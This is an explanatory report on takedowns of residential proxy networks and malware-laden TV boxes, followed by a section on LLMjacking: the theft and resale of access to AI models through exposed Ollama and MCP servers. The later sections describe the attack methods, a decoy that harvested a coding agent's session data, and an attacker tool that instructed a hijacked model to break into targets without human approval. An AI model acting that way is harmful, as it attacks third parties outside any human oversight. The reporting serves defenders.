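Proxyway adds that the FBI seized divinetworks.com, which supplied NetNut with another kind of proxy, using addresses obtained through contracts with internet service providers. These look like home addresses to a website, but they don't run through a phone or television box, so removing SDKs from home devices would not have affected this part of NetNut's supply.

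### How much of NetNut was left

GTIG estimated that NetNut had at least two million devices. Lumen's figure for Popa was similar, at 1.5 million to 2.5 million addresses a day. Jérôme Meyer, a researcher at the network security business Nokia Deepfield, thought the total could be far higher. Nokia was watching 26 of at least 359 servers that relayed Popa's traffic, and Meyer estimated that each handled 35,000 to 60,000 devices at once.

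Multiplying that by 359 gives between 12.6 million and 21.5 million devices, but this is probably too many. At 35,000 each, the 26 servers would have had 910,000 connections at any moment, yet Meyer saw only 750,000 different addresses in a day. Many devices must have been connected to several of the servers or sharing an address with another device. If most of the gap comes from devices connected to several servers, the multiplication counts the same devices repeatedly.

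In one week of June 2026, GTIG saw 316 threat clusters using addresses that it suspected were NetNut exit nodes. It had linked 550 groups to IPIDEA in January, but the two counts don't show which network criminals preferred, because they cover different weeks and networks of different sizes.

Google believed the July operation had cut NetNut's pool "by millions". Google had estimated the whole network at two million or more, so a cut of that size would mean that NetNut had either lost nearly everything or been considerably larger than two million.

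Qurium's *#Op NutCracker* provides some independent evidence of a large drop. It reports that Qurium saw NetNut's traffic fall sharply as the control domains went down one after another, but that major parts of the infrastructure were still running the next day, mainly in European data centres. Domain seizures had also left IPIDEA's servers running.

After that, the effect of the seizures is hard to separate from that of NetNut's own decisions. Globes' *Alarum Technologies slumps following FBI probe* (2026) reports that Alarum suspended traffic through the affected services for several days while it investigated. IPIDEA, by contrast, was operating again within hours.

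### Alarum's response

Alarum's lawyer, Omer Weiss, said the company would "fully cooperate" and wanted those responsible for any misuse of its infrastructure to face consequences. His statement presents Alarum as a possible victim of its customers or partners. The company told investors that neither it nor NetNut had heard formally from the FBI or any other authority.

Later in July, Alarum Technologies announced that it still didn't know the "exact root cause" of the disruption, although the FBI had already seized its domains. A charitable explanation is that Alarum could see the FBI's part in the failure but not everyone else's, since Google and other companies had acted separately.

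The company hired outside experts to investigate and announced that it would put some staff on unpaid leave and might dismiss others, together about a third of its workforce. It was also looking for a way to restart the service after a legal, technical and compliance review.

Alarum's shares lost about two-thirds of their value in a week. Globes put the company's market value at about 50 million shekels, 96% below its peak. According to *Alarum Technologies Ltd*, a notice from the law firm Scott+Scott, investors have since sued in a federal court in New Jersey, in a case covering people who bought shares between March 2025 and the day of the seizure. A late-September notice from another firm, Faruqi & Faruqi's *ALAR UPCOMING DEADLINE* (2026), gave a deadline of 5 October in the case, so any ruling on what Alarum told investors is probably some way off.

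None of this could have happened to IPIDEA, whose owner in Xuzhou had no American shareholders to inform and could launch new brands when the old ones lost their websites. A listed company has to explain an interruption to its investors and would struggle to hide a restart under another name from them. This pressure works only on companies like Alarum, though, and the trade may become harder to police if customers respond by moving to private companies in places where US courts have little influence.

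By November, Krebs on Security was calling NetNut "once sprawling", which suggests that the network had not returned to its old size, though the description is not a measurement.

### XCPE and the manufacturer

Factories kept shipping television boxes with malware after the seizure of NetNut's domains. On 2 November 2026, Google announced that it and several partners had dismantled XCPE, a backdoor (a hidden way for someone else to control a device) on more than 1.3 million boxes.

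Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) says with "high confidence" that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong Technology developed and ran the backdoor to make money. Videostrong makes devices and also designs them for other companies to sell, so a buyer might own one of its products without having seen the Videostrong name.

IPIDEA paid app developers to bring it devices, while Videostrong already had the devices and charged others for access. Videostrong's criminal affiliates loaded their own software modules onto the boxes. *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (Zorz, 2026) describes modules that secretly viewed advertisements, collected account details, installed more malware or turned the box into a residential proxy. The operators could also take screenshots, send keystrokes and run commands.

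According to GTIG, the boxes routinely downloaded SDKs from several proxy companies. Krebs on Security's list of these companies includes NetNut, Jaguar, IPWeb and Honeygain, which belongs to Oxylabs. IPIDEA is not on the list, although it was reselling IPWeb's connections in October. A listed company may not have known where its devices came from, since an affiliate could have signed up as an ordinary developer. Oxylabs did not respond to Krebs on Security's request for comment.

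#### How the backdoor got past Google's tests

Videostrong got past Google's certification tests by loading the malware immediately after a buyer first switched on the box, so a device could be clean when Google tested it. Google says it has closed this gap, changed how it reviews manufacturers and tightened its checks on the built-in software of certified televisions.

After the IPIDEA and NetNut operations, Google told consumers to check that their box was certified. Certification did not guarantee that a Videostrong box was safe, but it is still useful because Google can set rules for the manufacturer and punish it for breaking them.

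Good reviews didn't guarantee that a box was free of malware either. Synthient took apart a box sold under the brand MECOOL by Skyworth Technology, another Chinese company, and found Videostrong's malware on it. MECOOL's boxes had become far more popular after an endorsement in 2023 on Linus Tech Tips, a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers. A reviewer who tests picture quality and menus is unlikely to notice a hidden proxy.

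Synthient's examination supports Google's account, though Synthient was also a partner in the takedown. Synthient found the malware on another company's product, which fits Videostrong's business of designing for others. Google's claim that Videostrong acted on purpose is harder for outsiders to test. Neither Zorz nor Krebs on Security reports a reply from Videostrong.

#### The other ten million devices

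Google took legal action against the servers and domains that Videostrong used to control the boxes. It also targeted the control domains of more than a dozen malware families that had reached the boxes through the backdoor. The affiliates behind this malware had infected many other devices without Videostrong's help, and Google estimates that losing the domains will cut the affiliates off from at least ten million of those devices.

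Renting capacity from competitors probably helped IPIDEA recover. Acting against many suppliers at once leaves a damaged proxy company with fewer competitors to rent from, so the operation against the affiliates may matter more than the one against the manufacturer.

Google made its forecast of ten million within days of the operation, and the early forecast for IPIDEA had been hard to reconcile with measured losses. Synthient's Ben Brundage called the 1.3 million "highly conservative" and said this was probably the largest operation yet against television boxes with backdoors. He may be right about the number of infected devices, but only later measurements can show how many remain inaccessible to the affiliates.

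#### The ban on Videostrong

Google also banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices and from supplying software to companies that do. The ban covers any future subsidiaries and affiliates. Google controls certification, so it could impose the ban without a Chinese court's approval.

Videostrong will lose customers who want Google's apps on their products because of the ban, but it can still build uncertified boxes with the open-source version of Android and sell them to people who just want to watch pirated films. Google would also have to recognise a new company as an affiliate of Videostrong before it could apply the ban to that company.

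#### What remains on boxes already sold

The operation didn't remove the backdoor from the boxes in people's homes. Zorz explains that the backdoor's main component reinstalls itself from a protected part of the box's storage after each restart, so deleting the app doesn't get rid of it. The malware also turns off Play Protect and erases the record of what the user agreed to. Since August, the operators had been using a security flaw to write more programs into the system's own storage, where they are even harder to remove.

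Without working control servers, the backdoor cannot receive instructions. But an affiliate's module may already be on the box. If that module is a proxy SDK, it contacts the proxy company's servers instead of Videostrong's, and the box could keep relaying strangers' traffic if those servers still work. It is unclear how many of the proxy companies on Google's list lost their domains in the operation.

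Manufacturers usually fix faults in built-in software with an update. Few owners would want one from Videostrong, which Google accuses of installing the backdoor, and many don't know that the company made their box. The same malware was also on karaoke machines, advertising screens and telehealth devices. A family can unplug a television box without much trouble, but a patient may need a replacement before unplugging a telehealth device.

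### Proposals for rules

In early February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held a meeting of internet providers, security researchers and law enforcement to discuss residential proxies. It concluded that policymakers were giving the problem too little attention. The published account lists questions for policymakers to explore but contains no draft laws. Several companies have since gone further by setting their own rules.

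#### App stores and consent

The institute calls app stores a "key point of leverage" over software and asks what help they need to recognise proxy SDKs. Amazon already prohibits apps that provide proxy services to third parties, and Roku, which makes television streaming devices, reportedly bars developers from using proxy SDKs. Sean Simmons of Spur wants LG and Samsung to do the same.

The case for a ban is strongest on televisions, where a child who installs a game can enrol the household's connection in a proxy network. Include Security argues that a privacy policy is a poor way to inform television owners because they have to scroll through it with a remote control.

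A ban would also stop people who understand the deal from sharing their connections. Bleiberg notes that some owners install this software for a few dollars a month, and developers would lose a source of income. On phones, a clear mandatory consent screen with regular reminders might protect most people without a ban. But someone would have to check that developers showed it, and IPIDEA gave little evidence of checking.

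Store rules have limited reach. Qurium found one of Popa's control domains in dozens of pirated or modified streaming apps, which people generally get outside the official store. Extending the rules to cover such apps could conflict with efforts to limit the power of large platforms. The institute asks whether the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that makes those platforms more open to competitors, will help or hinder action against proxy SDKs.

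#### Checks on customers

Proxy companies could also be required to establish who their customers are before selling them access, as banks must under "know your customer" rules. Alarum said NetNut carried out such checks, but Spur reported in June that a person could sign up, pay and start sending traffic without any meaningful verification, and that some resellers required only a disposable email address and $5 in cryptocurrency.

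Proper checks would give investigators a name to start from and would deter some casual criminals. They would have to apply to resellers too, or attackers would buy from the least careful one. Even then, a skilled group could use a stolen identity or a shell company, and a provider in another country might ignore the rule.

Requiring identity documents would also burden lawful users. Some people use these services to watch matches that aren't available where they live, and others have good reasons to keep their location private. A database of their identity documents would be a target for theft.

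Customer checks also don't protect device owners, because they don't show where a network's connections come from. Oxylabs has some of the strictest customer checks in the industry, yet GTIG found that boxes infected with XCPE were downloading the SDK of Honeygain, an Oxylabs subsidiary. A rule requiring providers to document how each device joined would address this more directly, though the records would be only as reliable as the developers who supplied them.

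#### Device sales

The institute sees hardware retailers as the equivalent of app stores. They could refuse to stock devices that join proxy networks as soon as someone plugs them in. Much official advice is aimed at buyers. Openbaar Ministerie (2026), the Dutch public prosecution service, warns that people take a significant risk when they connect cheap, often Chinese, equipment to their home network without thinking.

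That advice is sensible but hard for someone choosing a television box to follow. Even a careful buyer could have chosen a MECOOL. A large online shop is better placed to act because it can buy samples, monitor their network activity and remove a product from sale for all its customers.

Enforcing this would be difficult. Manufacturers sell similar boxes under thousands of brand names and model numbers, so a seller could relist a banned product under a new name. Shops would also have to keep testing a device after switching it on, since XCPE wasn't there beforehand. The cost might drive honest small manufacturers out of the market. It would be reasonable to start by making shops remove models that researchers have already shown to be infected, which would require much less testing.

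#### Internet providers and police powers

Google wants internet providers to block the servers that control malicious proxy networks. Blocking works on any device in the home, including uncertified boxes that Play Protect can't cover, and the owner doesn't have to do anything. Such blocking would have been a useful addition to the January action.

It is hard for providers to decide what to block. In June, Infoblox reported that 65% of its customers had devices looking up domains related to residential proxies, and counted more than 500 billion such lookups a month. Some of that traffic must come from people who agreed to share their connections. If providers blocked all of it, they would in effect ban a business that is legal in many places, without a decision by a court or legislature. A published list with a way to appeal would reduce this problem, but operators could also use it to see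 when to move their servers.

The institute also asks which existing legal powers governments can use, and cites the action against 911 S5 as an example. The answer depends partly on how devices join the networks. The institute believes that very few of the devices have malware and that most run ordinary-looking software that also relays traffic. Prosecutors can fairly easily treat a secret backdoor as hacking, but their case is weaker when an app disclosed the proxy deep in its terms. Governments that want to act against networks built on such apps may first need a law defining consent.

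## The hijacked AI servers reported in the same week

The "AI Hijacks" in The Hacker News's recap were part of Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a campaign that sold access to AI models through an online marketplace. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), written for the security company Pillar Security, described the campaign on 28 January, the day Google announced its action against IPIDEA.

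The campaign is an example of LLMjacking, the unauthorised use or resale of someone else's access to a large language model. The term dates from May 2024. Morin's *LLMjacking* (2026), written for the cloud security company Sysdig, explains that the name echoes the older terms cryptojacking (mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers) and proxyjacking (selling other people's internet connections).

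### Why an AI server is worth stealing

Large language models need expensive hardware, so developers and businesses that build a model into their software often pay a company such as OpenAI to run it. The company charges by the amount of text the model processes, and the software sends a secret key that identifies the customer to bill. Other people download a free model and run it on their own computer with a program such as Ollama. A criminal can steal a key and use a model at the victim's expense, or find an unprotected self-hosted server and use it without a key.

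Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Owners can change this with one setting, perhaps to use the model from a laptop in another room. But *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Ollama doesn't require a login. If the new setting makes the server reachable from the internet, any stranger can use its models, copy them or add new ones.

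Unit 42 describes a large grey market for cheap access to AI models, which grew out of the high price of the most advanced models and restrictions on using them in some regions. Its sellers, known as transfer stations, charge a fraction of the official price. Some customers may live in a country where they can't buy the model legally.

The models on unprotected home and office servers are less attractive. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of exposed Ollama servers, found that most ran fairly small models. These can still write spam or phishing messages in bulk, and no AI company monitors them for abuse.

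A server is more useful to an attacker if its model can also use tools. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server connects a model to tools and data, such as a company's files, databases or chat system. An attacker who can reach an unprotected MCP server may be able to read those files or run commands. SentinelLABS reports that over 48% of the Ollama servers it saw advertised support for tools. A model can support tools that its owner has never connected, so the share of servers that attackers could use to do real damage this way was probably smaller.

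### How the campaign worked

According to Cohen and Fogel, the operation had three stages. Bots first searched the internet for AI servers that anyone could reach. Search engines such as Shodan and Censys, which list devices connected to the internet, make this fairly easy.

Computers tied to the marketplace then tested what the bots had found. They tried obvious dummy keys, requested lists of available models and checked the quality of the answers. On average, these tests came two to eight hours after the public scans, so an owner who exposed a server by mistake might have had only hours to notice.

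The last stage was the marketplace, silver.inc, which advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. It sold access at 40–60% below the normal price.

Cohen and Fogel report that the marketplace offered models from more than 30 providers. HackingPassion, a security blog, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among them. The Hacker News wrote that the marketplace offered more than 30 models, but each provider may have several.

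Unprotected Ollama servers could have supplied only part of what silver.inc advertised, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't let people download their leading models. To sell access to those models, silver.inc would have needed stolen keys, its own accounts or an unprotected gateway, which is a server that lets a company's staff share its paid AI accounts.

It is also unclear how many of the tested servers silver.inc later sold. In the longer version of their report, Cohen and Fogel trace the tests to an internet address in the same block as the marketplace. This suggests that the same people ran both, but a "bulletproof" host like the one silver.inc used may rent neighbouring addresses to unrelated criminals. A better check would be to buy access from silver.inc and see whether the request reached one of Pillar's own servers, but the published summaries don't mention such a purchase.

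Something close to that test happened by accident in August 2026, though the service involved may have had no connection to silver.inc. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, a repost from the SANS Internet Storm Center, describes how someone added a researcher's decoy AI server to an offer of "free" models. A real user's coding agent, an AI program that writes software, then sent the decoy its session history and information about the user's files. So some sellers pass their customers' requests to strangers' servers, and the customers can be victims too.

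Pillar calls this the first publicly attributed LLMjacking campaign. It attributes the campaign to someone using the name "Hecker", which appeared in a greeting on the marketplace's administration page. The greeting is good evidence of the alias, but not of the person's identity.

### What the 35,000 sessions count

Pillar observed the campaign with a honeypot, a decoy that imitates a badly protected system and records whoever contacts it. A honeypot needs little hardware. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an investigator who made a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, look like a powerful AI server by giving it 500 saved answers to choose from. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to contact a honeypot, so most visitors are looking for servers to exploit or study.

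Cohen and Fogel counted 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. They give an average of 972 a day, but 35,000 sessions over 40 days is 875 a day. Perhaps the decoy recorded on only 36 of those days.

More importantly, many of the sessions had nothing to do with silver.inc. The decoy attracted three groups of attackers. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a campaign looking for MCP servers, and Pillar found no confirmed connection between it and the marketplace. The Hacker News's recap treats the two as one campaign. Pillar's summary makes them easy to confuse because it also describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar as targeting MCP servers.

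A session also doesn't mean that someone stole anything. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports on 14 decoys that received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks of autumn 2026. Only about 6% of those addresses sent requests for a model to write something. Roughly three-quarters of the requests just collected information, such as which models were installed. If Pillar's visitors behaved similarly, most of the 35,000 sessions only probed the servers.

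HackingPassion reports that decoys run by the security company GreyNoise also recorded a lot of this activity, with 91,000 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. But decoys can't show how many real servers the campaign hijacked, and Pillar gives no estimate.

### The harm to owners and how to prevent it

The largest known losses are computing bills. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which led the action against IPIDEA, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) in November with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. According to Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some of the cases the report describes, and some organisations had lost $1 million by the time they cut off the attackers. Unit 42 says bills can grow this large because many AI companies don't cap usage and charge only at the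 end of a billing period, so the customer may not notice the theft until then.

Attackers could keep buying more computing power through these victims' cloud accounts. The owner of one Ollama server at home can't lose nearly as much, because the machine can do only so much work. They get a higher electricity bill and a slower model.

An intruder on any of these servers may be able to read private data, such as the customer records and source code that people paste into their conversations with a model. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes an Ollama flaw that let outsiders read conversations and secret keys from a server's memory. The security company Cyera disclosed the flaw in May 2026. A fixed version had been available since February, but it protected only the servers whose owners had installed it.

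An intruder who gets into an MCP server may also be able to reach the company's internal systems, so even a server with no valuable model on it is dangerous to expose.

Criminals have also begun to use hijacked models to attack other people. In June 2026, Sysdig saw a hacking tool running on someone else's exposed model. That summer, a decoy belonging to the security company Symantec captured another tool's instructions to the model, which were to find and break into new targets without asking a person for approval. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, notes that using hijacked models saves attackers money and keeps them anonymous. An AI company can ban an abusive customer, but in these attacks the customer is the victim whose model was hijacked.

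The basic defences are cheap and don't require AI security products, which Pillar sells. Requiring a login would stop opportunistic visitors like those Pillar recorded. Limiting how many requests each user can make reduces the bill and makes the server less useful to a reseller, though one request may be enough to steal a file. Cohen and Fogel advise keeping MCP servers off the public internet.

A login doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen a valid key, which was the usual means of access in the cases Google described. Morin recommends keys that expire sooner and have fewer permissions. She also wants security staff, not just the finance department, to look at any sudden rise in AI spending.

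### How many AI servers are exposed

Counts of exposed Ollama servers are as inconsistent as counts of proxies, partly because addresses change. SentinelLABS, working with Censys, found 175,108 servers over 293 days, but it saw 36% of them only once, and changing addresses may have inflated the total. About 23,000 persistent servers produced most of the activity.

A single search in April 2026 found about 25,000 servers, close to the size of that core. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a post on the blog insecurestack, compares this with the 1,139 that Cisco Talos found in September 2025 using the same search engine. Most of this 22-fold rise probably isn't real, because SentinelLABS's scans in 2025 were already finding far more servers than Talos did.

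Cyera's estimate in May was higher still, at roughly 300,000. In November the security company Rapid7 counted only 7,675, but it may have used a stricter test of what counts as open, so the lower count doesn't necessarily mean that owners had closed their servers. Censys (2026) reported in October that exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds had grown by 63% in nine months, which suggests that the problem was still getting worse.

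Few of these systems seem to require a password. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that the company Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI services, only 2% of which used HTTP authentication, a simple way for a web server to require a login. Some of the others may have used a different kind of login.

Rapid7's scan found signs that outsiders had accessed 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (55%), according to Cornelißen. On 3,091 of them, the list of models contained odd names that looked like markers, some of which included the server's own IP address. Another common sign was a model that someone had loaded from an IP address instead of a named website. This is much stronger evidence of intrusion than visits to a decoy, because these were real servers and someone had changed them. The scan doesn't show how many of the servers were for sale.

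The silver.inc marketplace was still operating when Pillar published its findings. Morin discussed the campaign a month later but added no new measurements. Nobody seems to have reported since then whether the marketplace has closed or whether police have identified "Hecker".

The trade has continued, and Google now sees some criminals specialising in breaking in and others in resale. It calls the resale services "LLM Mixers" because they combine access from many victims. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that one reseller, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, and that Google believes it runs on stolen keys.

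### How the business compares with IPIDEA's

No published source links Operation Bizarre Bazaar to IPIDEA, though people who scan for AI servers might well hide behind residential proxies, as other attackers do. Cohen and Fogel don't mention IPIDEA.

IPIDEA sold home internet connections and silver.inc sold computing power, and both could charge little because other people were paying for what they sold. That would also explain the unlimited plans that Jet Night and IPIDEA's brands offered. In both trades, resellers also hide the source from the buyer.

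IPIDEA could at least argue that some of its users had consented, since they had knowingly signed up. The owner of a hijacked AI server has not agreed to share it, even if they left it open by mistake.

Buyers of stolen AI access also take a greater risk with their own data than proxy customers do. A phone that relays a proxy customer's traffic normally can't read it, but an AI server has to read a request to answer it, so whoever controls the server can read it too.

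A hijacked AI server could also serve as a residential proxy. SentinelLABS found that about 32% of exposed Ollama servers were on telecom and residential networks. (It also puts 56% on fixed-access telecom networks, which include consumer internet providers, but HackingPassion reports that figure as the share in homes.) If a model on one of these servers can use tools to open web pages, an attacker could make it visit a site from the household's IP address, much as IPIDEA's customers did. SentinelLABS describes this as a risk but reports no cases.

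Cutting off the supply would also work differently. IPIDEA needed its own code on each device, whereas silver.inc didn't have to install anything. Seizing silver.inc's domain would interrupt its sales, but the servers would stay open to other sellers until their owners changed a setting.
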